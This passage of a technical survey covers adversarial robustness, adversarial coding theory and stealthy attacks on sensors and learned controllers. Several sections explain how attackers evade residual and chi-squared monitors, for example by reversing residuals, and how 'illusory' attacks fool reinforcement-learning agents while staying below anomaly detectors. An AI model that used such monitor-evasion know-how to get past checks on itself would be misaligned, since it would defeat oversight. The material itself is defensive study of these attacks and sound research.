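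A noise test can still expose a bad defence. Ford and colleagues ran one on several published defences that other researchers had already broken. These defences made harmful changes harder for the usual search methods to find, but the changes still existed. None of the defences made the network more accurate under noise, so a test that takes minutes would have raised doubts before anyone had built a better attack. The test would also have raised doubts about the digit classifier, which really did resist small changes. Failing a noise test is therefore a reason to examine a defence more closely but doesn't prove that the defence is bad.

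### Between a random direction and an attack

When an attack succeeds, it may have found one of many harmful directions or a very rare one. Rossolini (2026), in *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, measures which. Starting from a successful attack in direction v, the method works as follows:

1. Draw random noise with standard deviation 1 for each of the D values.
2. Add κ units in the direction v.
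3. Rescale the result to the size of the attack.
4. Repeat 256 times and count how often the classifier is wrong.

The perturbation is pure noise at κ = 0 and approaches the attack as κ grows. Rossolini uses the fourth root of D as the reference value for κ, which is just under 20 for ImageNet images. At that value, about 5% of the perturbation's length lies in the direction of the attack, compared with roughly 0.3% for pure noise.

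The main tests used 2,000 ImageNet pictures and four networks, with further tests on CIFAR-10. On ResNet-50, one of the four, a standard 20-step attack that could change each pixel by 4/255 succeeded on nearly every picture, while mildly biased noise at the reference value caused mistakes 1.5% of the time. Raising that rate to 25% required a κ of 244. When the change was instead limited to a Euclidean length of 1.0, the attack succeeded on 99.9% of pictures and the biased noise on 5.3%.

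The reference value of κ is a rule of thumb. At that value, the pictures most at risk were still largely the ones most at risk from pure noise, but the match was weakening quickly as κ grew. A different value would give a different percentage, but the gap is so large that the attack's success rate is plainly a poor estimate of the risk from noise. Even a search that tried 700,000 random perturbations per picture, and counted a picture as failed if any of them worked, found far fewer failures than the attacks did, except when the permitted changes were large.

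A weaker attack was more informative about noise. A one-step method succeeded on only 92.9% of the ResNet-50 pictures, but biased noise around its directions caused mistakes 9.4% of the time. The 20-step attack optimises so precisely that it often lands in a narrow pocket of mistakes, while the cruder method tends to find broad ones. Rossolini also designed an attack that averages over noisy copies at each step, which raised the mistake rate under biased noise to 10.6% and still succeeded on 99.0% of pictures.

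Mildly biased noise mostly caused errors on images the network was already unsure about. Low confidence may therefore be a useful warning of errors caused by noise, even though attackers can easily make the network misclassify images that it labels with high confidence.

### Erased bits and what the opponent has seen

Communication theory has an exact version of this comparison. Suppose a sender encodes a message as 1,000 bits, and 300 of them arrive as blanks. The rate of a code is the number of message bits per transmitted bit. As Sarwate (2025), in *Communication against restricted adversaries*, explains, the best achievable rate for long messages depends on how the blanks come about:

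- If they fall without regard to the transmitted bits, the rate can approach 0.7.
- If an opponent chooses them after seeing the transmitted bits, it is at most 0.4.

The number of blanks is the same in both cases. An opponent who has seen the codeword (the transmitted bits) can look for another codeword that differs from it in no more than 300 places, and blank exactly those places. The receiver then cannot tell which of the two the sender meant. To prevent this, the designer has to keep all codewords more than 300 places apart, which leaves room for fewer messages. (The gap depends on using bits. With larger symbols, Reed–Solomon codes reach 0.7 against any choice of blanks.)

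An opponent needs very little knowledge to create the gap. If the opponent must decide about each bit knowing all the earlier ones but not the current one, the sender can still reach 0.7. If the opponent also sees the current bit, but not the later ones, the limit drops to 0.4. An opponent who misses more than 30% of the bits does no more harm than chance.

Claude Shannon founded the branch of coding theory that treats errors as random, and Richard Hamming founded the branch that assumes the worst case. *Codes for adversaries* (Dey, Jaggi and colleagues, 2024) argues that for several modern systems Shannon's view may be too optimistic and Hamming's too pessimistic. It studies adversaries between these two extremes.

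One such opponent wants to do harm and knows the code and the message, but not the exact bits sent. The sender can hide those bits by making random choices while encoding, so that one message can become many different codewords. Guruswami and Smith (2010), in *Optimal Rate Code Constructions for Computationally Simple Channels*, consider flipped bits, which are harder to handle than blanks because the receiver doesn't know where they are. For random flips of a fraction p of the bits, the best rate is 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). They built efficient codes that approach the same rate against any pattern of that many flips, provided the opponent chooses it without seeing the codeword. Earlier researchers had proved that such codes exist but hadn't shown how to use them efficiently.

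At p = 0.25, the rate is about 0.19 against random flips and against this opponent, but zero against one who sees the codeword.

The simplest way to get this protection is for the sender and receiver to share a secret shuffle of the bits. The opponent still picks which positions to attack, but the flips land on random parts of the message. Guruswami and Smith remove the need for a prior secret by hiding a description of the shuffle inside the codeword, in a form that the receiver can recover and the opponent cannot target. If the sender makes no random choices, an opponent who knows the message also knows the codeword, and the protection is lost.

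In this setting, therefore, an opponent's malice and freedom to choose the worst pattern don't hurt the sender unless the opponent also knows the transmitted bits. The √d law has a similar explanation. An attacker who doesn't know which way the boundary lies can do little better than pick a random direction, and so needs a change √d times longer than an attacker who does know. Keeping a network secret only partly hides that direction, because attacks developed on one network often work on another.

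### Where the comparison with agents stops

The sender of a message can encode it with redundancy and secret randomness. When a robot senses a wall or a road sign, no sender encodes the signal, so the robot's designer can randomise only what happens after it arrives, unless the robot emits the signal itself, as sonar does. Randomized smoothing adds noise at this later stage. An attacker cannot predict the noise, but can still use a copy of the network to learn which direction of change to the input is harmful on average.

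Wang and colleagues describe noise that depends on the scene, such as motion blur. In coding theory, an adversary who has seen the codeword can likewise make the errors depend on it, but scene-dependent noise involves no adversary.

The coding results are limits on the best possible design, so no binary code can exceed the rate of 0.4. The classifier experiments describe particular networks, and a better training method could raise the 46.34% that one method achieved under attack on one set of pictures.

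Finally, an agent's actions change what it observes next, whereas a codeword stays the same whatever the receiver does with the first few bits. The agent's own errors can lead it into situations where the distance to a harmful mistake is shorter, and a noise test on recorded images can miss those situations.

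## Attacks that stay hidden within the noise

A limit on the size of the errors does not describe an attacker who can write sensor readings directly. But many systems have a monitor that raises an alarm when readings look wrong, and then the machine stops or a simpler controller takes over. An attacker who wants to do lasting damage has to avoid the alarm. Such an attacker is limited by how easily the monitor can tell false readings from genuine ones, which ordinary sensor noise makes harder.

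### How a residual monitor works

A residual monitor compares each reading with the one a Kalman filter predicted. The most common version is the chi-squared detector, which Hashemi, Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems*, use to compare attacks. It combines the residuals r of all the sensors into one number:

z = rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r

Here Σ is the covariance of the residuals in normal operation. With one sensor, z is the squared residual divided by the residual's usual variance. The detector raises an alarm when z exceeds a threshold α.

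If the noise is normally distributed, z has a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are sensors, so an engineer can calculate the threshold α for any false-alarm rate. For a rate of 1%, α is 6.63 with one sensor and 9.21 with two. With one sensor, the alarm goes off when the residual is more than 2.6 standard deviations from zero.

With normally distributed noise, some false alarms are unavoidable. At ten readings a second, a 1% false-alarm rate means one every ten seconds, which no operator would tolerate. Cutting that to one a day requires a threshold of about 4.9 standard deviations, so the detector ignores any deviation below that.

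### The room that noise leaves

The robot driving towards a wall has wheel slip of 0.08 m per step and sensor noise of 0.10 m. After a few steps, the standard deviation of its residuals settles at about 0.15 m and the filter's gain at about 0.54. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, a residual of 0.38 m raises no alarm. An attacker who keeps every residual just below that, always in the direction that makes the wall seem farther away, adds about 0.2 m of error to the estimate at each reading, or about 2 m after ten readings.

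Hashemi and colleagues call this a zero-alarm attack. An operator might notice it because the usual false alarms stop, so the paper also defines a hidden attack, which raises alarms at exactly the normal rate. This gives the attacker more freedom. A residual that raises an alarm can be any size, so counting alarms puts no limit on how far a hidden attack can push the system.

Both attacks require perfect knowledge of the dynamics, the filter and the detector, and the ability to read and change every sensor at every step. Hashemi and colleagues compare planning for such an attacker to designing a building for a thousand-year earthquake. Few real attackers have that much access, but a system that withstands one who does will also withstand those with less.

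A better detector would catch the robot's attacker, because residuals that all fall on one side are suspicious even if each is small. One common improvement adds up z over a window of recent readings. Chattopadhyay and Mitra (2018), in *Security against false data injection attack in cyber-physical systems*, describe an attack from earlier work that defeats this version too, by replacing each residual with its negative. The original residuals follow a bell curve centred on zero, which is symmetric, so the reversed residuals have the same distribution and the detector's alarm rate does not change.

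The filter, however, now corrects its estimate in the wrong direction every time. For the robot, the resulting error grows like a random walk, typically reaching 0.16 m × √n after n readings, or 1.6 m after 100. The zero-alarm attack would have produced an error of 20 m by then, so staying completely hidden prevents the attacker from doing most of the damage in this case, but the robot still hits the wall.

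### Limits on every possible detector

Reversing the residuals defeats any monitor that has only these readings, including the chi-squared detector. The readings have the same distribution with or without an attack, so the monitor can do no better than guess. To state this generally, researchers treat detection as a choice between two hypotheses, "no attack" and "attack". If a detector ignores the data and guesses, its false-alarm probability equals its detection probability.

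An attack is strictly stealthy if no detector has a detection probability above its false-alarm probability. Most attacks don't meet this definition, so there are also graded ones. Two papers use the name "ε-stealthy" for different definitions.

- Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017), in *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, limit the speed at which evidence builds up. If a detector keeps its rate of missed attacks below some fixed level, its false-alarm probability after k readings can fall no faster than about e^(−εk).
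- Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022), in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, limit the total. At no time does any detector's detection probability exceed its false-alarm probability by more than ε.

The second definition is stricter. Under the first, evidence can keep growing, so a patient detector may eventually become almost certain.

Both papers measure the evidence with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each possible set of readings, take the logarithm of how many times more probable it is under attack than without one. The KL divergence is the average of this number when an attack is in fact under way. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical, which is the case of strict stealth. For normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means that differ by Δ,

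KL divergence = Δ² / (2σ²) per independent reading

Bai and colleagues' definition corresponds to a limit of ε on the divergence per reading. Khazraei and colleagues' definition is met if the total divergence over the whole attack stays below log(1/(1 − ε²)).

### A shift of half a standard deviation

Suppose the robot is parked at a charging dock exactly 2 m from the wall, and someone may have added 0.05 m, half the sensor's standard deviation, to its distance readings. The best test that treats false alarms and missed attacks equally averages the readings and raises an alarm if the average is above 2.025 m, halfway between 2 m and 2.05 m. After n readings, the test is wrong with probability Φ(−√n/4).

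| Readings | Total KL divergence | Chance that the best test is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 40% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 31% |
| 16 | 2 | 16% |
| 50 | 6.25 | 4% |
| 100 | 12.5 | 0.6% |

Four readings are hardly better than a guess for detecting the shift, but fifty are nearly conclusive. Under the first definition, the shift is ε-stealthy for ε = 0.125 however long it lasts. Under the second, it soon stops being ε-stealthy for any useful ε, because after 50 readings the detection probability is already 92 percentage points above the false-alarm probability.

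The dock matters more than the number of readings. If nobody knows the true distance, readings from a wall 2.00 m away with the offset have exactly the same distribution as readings from a wall 2.05 m away without it, so no number of readings can distinguish the two cases.

### The price of staying hidden

How much harm can an attacker do at a given level of stealth? Bai and colleagues answer this for linear systems in which the attacker replaces the commands sent to the motors or valves while the sensors stay honest. They measure damage as the long-run average squared error of the filter's predictions, relative to the normal variance of the residuals. With one sensor, the most damage h that an ε-stealthy attack can add is the solution of

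h − log(1 + h) = 2ε

At ε = 0 the solution is h = 0, so a strictly stealthy attacker does no damage. At ε = 0.01, h is 0.21, and at ε = 1 it is about 3.5. For small ε the damage grows with the square root of ε, which favours cautious attackers. An attacker who reduces ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 takes a hundred times longer to detect but still does a tenth of the damage.

An attacker can reach this limit if the commands can produce any desired pattern of sensor outputs. The attacker needs to know the system's parameters and the controller's intended command. Surprisingly, knowing the true state as well does not let the attacker do more harm.

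Bai and colleagues' theorem that a strictly stealthy attack does no damage is reassuring only for systems whose sensors an attacker cannot reach. If no one has tampered with the sensors, anything that disturbs the filter's predictions also shows up in the readings. An attacker who writes the readings can remove that evidence, which is why the reversed residuals could send the robot off course undetected.

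### False images that obey the physics

Khazraei and colleagues examine an attacker who can replace camera images and, where necessary, change other sensor readings. In their model, a neural network or another controller steers the machine using images and ordinary sensor readings, and an anomaly detector checks both. The attacker knows the machine's dynamics and the design of the whole system, but does not need to know the neural network or how noisy the sensors are.

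These attacks can change an image by any amount, as long as the false sequence stays statistically close to a genuine one. A picture taken from the middle of a lane differs in many pixels from one taken near the edge, but it is still an ordinary picture. A detector that looks for altered pixels would find nothing, and a certificate for small pixel changes would not apply.

The attack depends on the machine being unstable without control, like a broomstick balanced on a hand. Take a machine with one state x, command u and random disturbance w:

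x(t+1) = a x(t) + u(t) + w(t), with a > 1

Suppose the images show a false state x − s, where x is the true state and s is the gap between them. If the gap grows as the uncontrolled machine would, so that s(t+1) = a s(t), then the false state follows the same equation as the true state. The controller keeps the false state steady while the true state moves away as the gap grows. The only trace is the initial jump, which the attacker can make almost as small as desired.

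This is why a machine that diverges quickly is more exposed. A 1 mm gap that grows by 10% per step takes 73 steps to reach 1 m, but one that grows by 50% takes only 18. In the theorem, the attack's chance of success is the probability that ordinary noise stays within certain limits until the gap has grown that large, and noise is more likely to stay within them over fewer steps.

A controller that settles quickly, which engineers normally want, also helps the attacker, at least when the machine's dynamics are nonlinear. In that case, the false state doesn't exactly follow the dynamics of the unattacked machine, and the mismatch acts as a series of small disturbances. A fast controller suppresses these before they add up enough to reveal the attack. Accurate perception also helps the attacker. If the neural network makes large errors, the theorem may no longer guarantee that the attack stays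 hidden, but the machine will also perform badly when nobody is attacking it.

When the dynamics are nonlinear, it also matters how well the attacker can estimate the true state during the attack, though this makes no difference for a linear machine. An attacker with an exact estimate can make ε as close to zero as they like, provided the theorem's other conditions hold, but one with no estimate has to trade stealth against how far the machine moves.

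The paper has two simulated case studies:

- **A pendulum balanced upright.** The attack tipped it into the unsafe range. The detector's residuals stayed at their normal level when the attacker had a reasonably good estimate of the angle, and also when the attacker used only the dynamics. They rose when the attacker relied on a poor estimate.
- **A car keeping its lane at 25 m/s.** The attack moved the car to the left or right of the road centre, depending on the attacker's choice. Over 1,000 runs, two detectors with a false-alarm rate of 5% raised alarms as often during the attack as before it.

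In both cases the attacker controlled the camera and a second sensor (angular velocity for the pendulum, heading for the car). Protecting that second sensor would violate one of the paper's assumptions. The theorems give sufficient conditions for an attack to exist, so a machine that doesn't meet them may still be vulnerable. Khazraei and colleagues suggest that machines that are stable without control are secure against such attacks, but do not prove it.

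### Illusory attacks on learned agents

*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to agents trained by reinforcement learning. The attacker tries to lower the agent's reward while keeping the KL divergence between the normal and the attacked sequence of observations and actions below ε. The paper calls an attack with zero divergence a perfect illusory attack.

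Their simplest example has one decision. The world is in state 1 a third of the time and in state 2 otherwise, and the right action depends on the state. An attacker who always shows the wrong state reduces the average reward from 1 to 0, but the agent then observes state 1 two thirds of the time, which reveals the attack. A perfect illusory attacker shows the wrong state every time in state 1 and half the time in state 2. The agent still observes state 1 exactly a third of the time, but it chooses wrongly two thirds of the time, and its average reward is 1/6. No test on the observations can detect this attack, because it changes how they relate to the true state without changing how often each one appears.

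They then trained attacks on four simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a two-legged figure run. The agents had a published anomaly detector with a false-positive rate of 3%. It almost always caught older attacks, which limit only the size of each change, but rarely caught the illusory ones. The older attacks did more damage when alarms were ignored, but the illusory attacks did the most damage once episodes with an alarm counted as failures for the attacker.

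Hardening the agents could not replace detection when the changes were large. Randomized smoothing improved performance under attack by an average of 61% when changes were limited to 0.05 per step, but by only 15% when the limit was 0.2. Training against an attacker improved performance by 10% and 8% at the same limits.

Ten people also watched videos of two of the tasks and judged whether each showed the same system they had seen in an introductory video. They usually recognised the older attacks as suspicious. They called illusory attacks suspicious about as often as unattacked runs. The difference was not statistically significant, but with ten participants the study could easily have missed a moderate one.

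Franzmeyer and colleagues adjusted ε in each task to the sensitivity of the detector they were testing, so a more sensitive detector might catch the same attacks. Only a perfect illusory attack is safe from every detector. The attacker in these tests also knew how the environment worked and could practise against a fixed copy of the agent.

*Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Rani and Franceschetti, 2026) centers on that knowledge. The agent has learned how much future reward to expect from each action in each state. An attacker who has watched the system for a while feeds the agent fabricated rewards and next states. If the attacker's model of the system is slightly wrong, these will not, on average, match the agent's expectations. The detector raises an alarm when the mismatch is larger than the agent's own learning error could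 explain.

It guarantees detection without false alarms, in the long run, if and only if

Φ > 2(1 + γ) ε̄

Here ε̄ is an upper limit on the error in the agent's learned values, and γ is the weight it gives to future reward. Φ is the smallest mismatch that the attacker's modelling error causes in any state-action pair. The agent must therefore know its world better than the attacker does, and its learning time must grow in proportion to the attacker's. Errors in the attacker's model that leave the expected reward unchanged do not count. Because Φ is a minimum, the guarantee is lost if the attacker has modelled even one state-action pair perfectly, although the detector may still work in practice.

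### Adding a secret signal

Several defences try to create a difference that the attacker cannot remove. According to *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence* (2026), relatively few detectors are designed to account for stealth, and many treat attacks as ordinary anomalies. Each defence that does address stealth also assumes that there is something the attacker cannot know or tamper with.

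A watermark is a small random signal that the controller adds to its own commands. Genuine sensor readings reflect this signal, whereas a replay attack feeds the controller old recordings that reflect an earlier one. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to cameras. A neural network predicts how a compressed version of the image should change after each watermarked command, and a robot arm slows to a stop if the images keep differing from the predictions.

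The design assumes that the attacker cannot observe the watermark. Normal control and the emergency stop both rely on trusted measurements of the arm's own position and speed, so an attacker who could falsify those measurements would defeat the fallback as well.

The watermark is a disturbance acting on the machine, as *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) points out, so it makes control worse even when there is no attack. But a weak watermark provides very little evidence. Suppose its effect on a reading has half the standard deviation of the normal residual. During a replay the old effect is present and the new one is missing, which raises the residual's variance by 50%. The KL divergence is then about 0.05 per reading. With a watermark one fifth as strong, it is about 0.0001, so a detector would need more than 400 times as many readings. Parameshwaran and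 colleagues therefore let a learned policy adjust the strength, based on how strongly the detector already indicates an attack.

Watermarks do not help against an attacker who adds an error to the true readings. *Coding Schemes for Securing Cyber-Physical Systems Against Stealthy Data Injection Attacks* (Miao, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) proves this for linear systems with a Kalman filter and a chi-squared detector. The true readings respond to the watermark, so the altered ones do too, and the attack changes the residual by the same amount with or without the watermark. The false camera images are also shifted versions of the true scene, so for a linear machine they would show the correct response to a watermark.

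### Encoding the readings

Miao, Zhu and colleagues propose multiplying the sensors' combined readings by a secret matrix before transmission and reversing the operation at the receiver. This recovers the original readings but distorts anything an attacker added in transit. For example, an attack on a moving robot has to keep the false position consistent with the false speed, and the decoding breaks that consistency by mixing the two. Under the paper's conditions, the change in the residual then grows without limit, so the system can detect an attack designed for the uncoded version. The scheme needs less computation than encrypting every reading.

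Encoding the readings with a matrix works only if the matrix stays secret and reaches both ends safely. An attacker who collects enough readings and commands may be able to estimate the matrix, so the system has to change it from time to time. A fixed code doesn't protect a single sensor, because multiplying a hidden attack by a constant only rescales it, and it stays hidden. A fixed code also can't stop a replay of encoded readings until the matrix changes, because the old data still decodes correctly.

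The scheme also assumes that the readings are correct before they are encoded. Chattopadhyay and Mitra mention an attacker who puts a heater next to a temperature sensor. The sensor then measures and encodes a real but misleading temperature, which neither coding nor encryption can correct.

### Comparing with an independent reference

A reference the attacker cannot alter would expose the heater, as the known distance to the dock exposed the offset. An earlier detector that Chattopadhyay and Mitra discuss catches the reversed residuals by comparing suspect sensors with a few safe ones, but engineers must know which sensors are safe. The reference must also measure something the attack disturbs, and be precise enough to reveal the error before it does harm. In the dock example, four readings would not have been enough.

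Chattopadhyay and Mitra drop the requirement for known safe sensors and instead assume a limit on how many sensors the attacker controls at once. Their detector compares estimates from different groups of sensors and looks for disagreement. In simulations with a low false-alarm rate, its detection probability was up to 75% higher than that of the earlier detector, even though the earlier one had safe sensors.

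## Guarantees that limit how many sensors are false

A designer can limit how many sensors are wrong instead of how large an error can be. Under this perturbation model, a false sensor may report anything, but most sensors must be correct apart from ordinary noise.

### Two explanations for the same readings

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, study a linear machine with p sensors. (This is Hamza Fawzi. Alhussein Fawzi worked on the √d law.)

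x(t+1) = A x(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + e(t)

The vector y(t) contains the readings, and e(t) contains whatever an attacker adds to them. The entry in e(t) is always zero for a correct sensor and can be any number for a false one. At most q sensors are false, and it is not known which, but they stay the same throughout. Fawzi and colleagues defend this assumption of a fixed set by arguing that taking over a sensor takes much longer than estimating the state, and that an attacker has no reason to give one up. *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) still makes it. The equations contain no random noise, and adding known motor commands to them would not change the result.

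An estimator can always recover the state if and only if any two different states would produce different readings on more than 2q sensors.

Suppose that at most two sensors are false, and that only four sensors can distinguish a wall 2 m away from a wall 5 m away. If two of the four report 2 m and the other two report 5 m, either pair could be the false one, so no algorithm can determine which distance is right. With a fifth such sensor, at least three would report the true distance, and the wrong distance would be possible only if all three were false, which exceeds the limit of two.

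A system can tolerate q false sensors only if the remaining sensors still determine the state after any 2q are removed. If the designer knew which sensors were false, surviving the loss of q would be enough. Error-correcting codes have the same property. Correcting flipped bits requires codewords about twice as far apart as filling in the same number of missing bits, because the receiver doesn't know which bits were flipped.

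For almost all choices of A and C, the machine can tolerate false sensors if fewer than half are false, but real machines can be exceptions. Fawzi and colleagues simulated a power network with 35 sensors that can't tolerate even one false sensor if an attacker can choose any of them, although the general result would suggest a limit of 17. Only one sensor measured a generator's rotor angle, and the other 34 could not determine the state without it.

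They kept that sensor correct in their simulations and picked the false ones at random. Their estimator recovered the state in every run with up to four false sensors and in more than 90% of runs with up to 12. These figures are for randomly chosen sensors, so they do not guarantee anything against an attacker who picks the worst ones.

The best possible estimator looks for the state that requires the fewest false sensors, which is NP-hard in general. Fawzi and colleagues instead minimised the total size of the discrepancies, which is much faster but can fail in cases that the best estimator would solve.

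### Seven sensors with an index of 5

*Linear system security* (Tang, Kuijper and colleagues, 2018) summarises a system's tolerance of false sensors with a security index, the smallest number of sensors an attacker must falsify to make the readings fit a different state perfectly. Its example system has seven sensors and an index of 5.

A robot approaching a wall at constant speed has this index if five of its sensors measure distance and two measure speed. Two runs that differ only in starting distance produce the same speed readings, so only the five distance sensors can distinguish them. Two runs at different speeds produce different readings on all seven sensors, because the distances also change at different rates.

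| False sensors | What the robot can do without noise |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Detect the falsification and correct it |
| 3 or 4 | Detect it, but perhaps not correct it |
| 5 or more | Perhaps not even detect it |

An attacker who adds 3 m to all five distances produces exactly the readings of a robot that started 3 m farther away. If the attacker adds 3 m to only three of them, the conflict with the other two makes the error detectable, but the explanation with the fewest false sensors is wrong. If only two distance sensors are false, the three correct ones are enough to determine how far away the robot started.

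Replacing the two speed sensors with distance sensors would raise the index to 7, and the robot could then correct any three false sensors. The protection therefore depends on what the sensors measure as well as how many there are.

### Random noise in every sensor

Real sensors disagree slightly even when all of them are correct, so an estimator cannot simply look for readings that match exactly. Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015), in *Secure State Estimation*, give every sensor normally distributed noise and let an attacker change up to q of them arbitrarily. For the robot with q = 2, their method works as follows:

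1. For each of the 21 ways to choose five of the seven sensors, run a Kalman filter on those five.
2. Over a long period, compare the readings of every group of three sensors within the five with the filter's estimate.
3. Accept the five if no group's average squared mismatch is larger than noise would explain.
4. Use the estimate from an accepted set.

The accepted set may still contain one or two false sensors, but at least three of the five are correct. Any three of the robot's sensors include a distance sensor, so they are enough to determine the state. The mismatch at a correct sensor combines the estimate's error with the sensor's own noise. These are independent, so the average squared mismatch is the sum of their average squares. The designer knows how large the noise should be, so if the mismatch is no larger than expected, the estimate's error is small.

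Mishra and colleagues prove that, over a long enough period and with probability as close to 1 as desired,

average squared error ≤ largest P(S) over all sets S of p − q sensors + a small margin

Here P(S) is the average squared error of a Kalman filter that uses only the sensors in S, when none of them is under attack. No method can guarantee a lower worst-case error, because an attacker can make the q false sensors always report zero. Even an estimator given the list of false sensors would then get information only from the others.

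Suppose the robot relies on its current distance readings, each with a standard deviation of 10 cm. The average of five correct readings has a standard deviation of 4.5 cm. If two are unusable, the average of the other three has a standard deviation of 5.8 cm, so tolerating arbitrary falsehoods in two sensors increases the standard deviation by a little over a centimetre.

Neither simpler model gives this figure. A guarantee against random noise would give an error of 4.5 cm, but a single distance sensor that is wrong by 3 m shifts the average by 60 cm. The noise-free theorem guarantees exact recovery of the state, which is impossible with real sensors. The joint model shows how accurate the estimate will be and how much accuracy the designer gives up for protection.

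The bound applies to an average over time, so it permits a large error at one moment and does not by itself prevent the robot from hitting the wall. The proof also assumes that the attacker cannot predict the noise in the correct sensors. An attacker who could predict it might time the false readings so that the estimate's error and the noise partly cancel, which would make the mismatch look normal.

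### Acting safely without finding the false sensors

A robot can sometimes stay safe without knowing which sensors are false. *Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) assumes that up to q sensors may report anything and that the noise in the others never exceeds a fixed limit. The filter leaves out each possible group of q sensors in turn and works out which states fit the remaining readings. Of the actions that are safe in all of these states, it then picks the one closest to the planned action.

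Suppose three of the robot's seven sensors may be false, which is one more than it can correct. If three distance sensors read 5 m and two read 2 m, either distance is possible, so the robot prepares to stop for a wall 2 m away. This approach requires the state to remain determined after the loss of any q sensors, rather than the 2q needed for correction. The robot's index is 5, so q can be as high as 4.

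*Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2024) calls an attack "severe" when it affects too many sensors for the state to be recovered uniquely. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) points out that the state with the most votes may then be one the attacker invented. Its algorithm therefore keeps every state that at most q sensors contradict.

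Sometimes no action is safe in all the possible states, for example when an aircraft could be near either edge of a runway. Tan and colleagues' theorem assumes that a suitable action always exists. When their filter found no safe action in drone tests, they ordered the drone to stop moving, which an aeroplane could not do. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) drops the theorem's assumption for systems that can survive the loss of 2q sensors.

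In one of these tests, the drone had to stay within 3 m of the centre of a square along each axis. When the attacker shifted one position signal by 1.5 m, the drone left the square with an ordinary safety filter but stayed inside with the new one, although it kept farther from one edge. But the second position signal was an exact copy of the first, and the attacker altered only one of them. If a false satellite signal had corrupted the position before the software copied it, both signals would have given the same wrong position.

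### Independent failures and shared causes

The theorems take the limit q as given, so a designer still needs to know how likely it is that more sensors will fail. Suppose each of the robot's seven sensors gives false readings with probability 1 in 1,000, independently of the others. There are 35 ways to choose three of the seven, so the probability that three or more are false is

35 × (1/1,000)³ ≈ 3.5 in 100 million

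If a single event that falsifies three sensors occurs once in 100,000 runs, the risk is almost 300 times higher.

Suppose the robot works outdoors and three of its five distance readings come from satellite receivers and a map, while the other two come from lasers. One false satellite signal can shift all three satellite-based readings by the same 3 m. This exceeds the limit of two false sensors, although the attacker has produced only one signal. An average of the five distances would be off by 1.8 m. A method that minimizes the number of sensors judged false would reject the two lasers and be off by 3 m.

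The designer can avoid this by counting sources instead of sensors. The three receivers then count as one source and the lasers as two more. With three sources, the robot can tolerate one false source, so the two lasers now outvote the satellite signal. But fog could affect both lasers, in which case they should also count as one source. With only two sources, the robot can detect a disagreement but cannot tell which source is right. The designer can group the sensors correctly only if they have thought of the causes of error that the sensors share.

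A single cause can make several sensors fail without an attacker. On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed into the sea near Perpignan, France, killing all seven people on board. *Information Sheet I*, from the French air accident investigation agency BEA, reports that two angle-of-attack sensors stopped moving during level flight and stayed stuck until the end of the flight. According to AIN's *Accident A320 Crew Did Not Notice Jammed AOA Probes* (2010), maintenance technicians had rinsed the aircraft without properly protecting the sensors, and the water inside them froze at altitude.

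The aircraft's stall protection did not work with two of the three sensors blocked, according to the accident summary *A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008*. The crew lost control while testing that protection at low speed. The frozen sensors contributed to the accident, but AIN reports that the investigators mainly blamed the pilots' improvised test procedure, which left them too busy to notice the problem.

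If each sensor froze independently on one flight in 1,000, at least two of the three would freeze on about three flights in a million. That figure does not apply to a flight after a single rinse has let water into two of the sensors.

### Coordinated attacks and learned perception

*Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (Andersson and Dán, 2026) describes a method for identifying false sensors during a run. The system maps which sensors contribute to which parts of the state. In the test, a cart balances a pole and a camera measures both the cart's position and the pole's angle, so alarms about both quantities raise the probability that the camera is false. If the evidence is unclear, the controller can choose a push that should produce different readings depending on which sensors are false, as long as the push is safe in either case. It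 then ignores the sensors that are probably false.

In 50 simulations of each attack, the pole fell much less often than with earlier methods, which always failed in the longer attacks. When attacks on two sensors overlapped, the extra pushes helped the system detect sooner that one attack had ended.

The calculation treats attacks on different sensors as independent. Andersson and Dán consider this reasonable because a powerful attacker could target any sensor, but that doesn't make the attacks independent. If the same intruder takes over two sensors together, the calculation underestimates how often both are false. The system coped with attacks on several sensors in simulations, but those attacks used fixed offsets that weren't designed to exploit the independence assumption.

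Self-driving cars combine different kinds of sensor partly because a false object in the laser data should be missing from the camera image. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) examines an attacker who adds matching false objects to both, which defeats this check. The experiments fed the false detections directly to the software instead of reproducing the physical attack, so they are evidence of a weakness in how the software combines its inputs, but not of how easily someone could exploit it on a road.

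Even a single false sensor can be a problem if the software relies on it too heavily. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested five ways of combining a camera with radar against eight kinds of disturbance to the images and three to the radar data. Adding a second kind of sensor was not enough to make the systems robust, partly because they depend mainly on the camera.

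Guarantees for learned perception often limit the size of the change to the input rather than the number of false sensors. The filter by Rober and colleagues does this, and such guarantees don't cover an attacker who replaces the whole camera image. Tan and colleagues' filter allows a sensor's output to be entirely false, but requires a firm limit on the errors of all the correct sensors. Fog can push the error of a camera with a neural network past that limit, and the sensor then counts as false even though nobody has attacked it. Three such cameras in the same fog count as three false sensors. The designer could raise the error limit to allow for fog, but more states would then be consistent with the sensor readings, and the filter would more often have no action that is safe in all of them.

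## Observations that look normal but say something false

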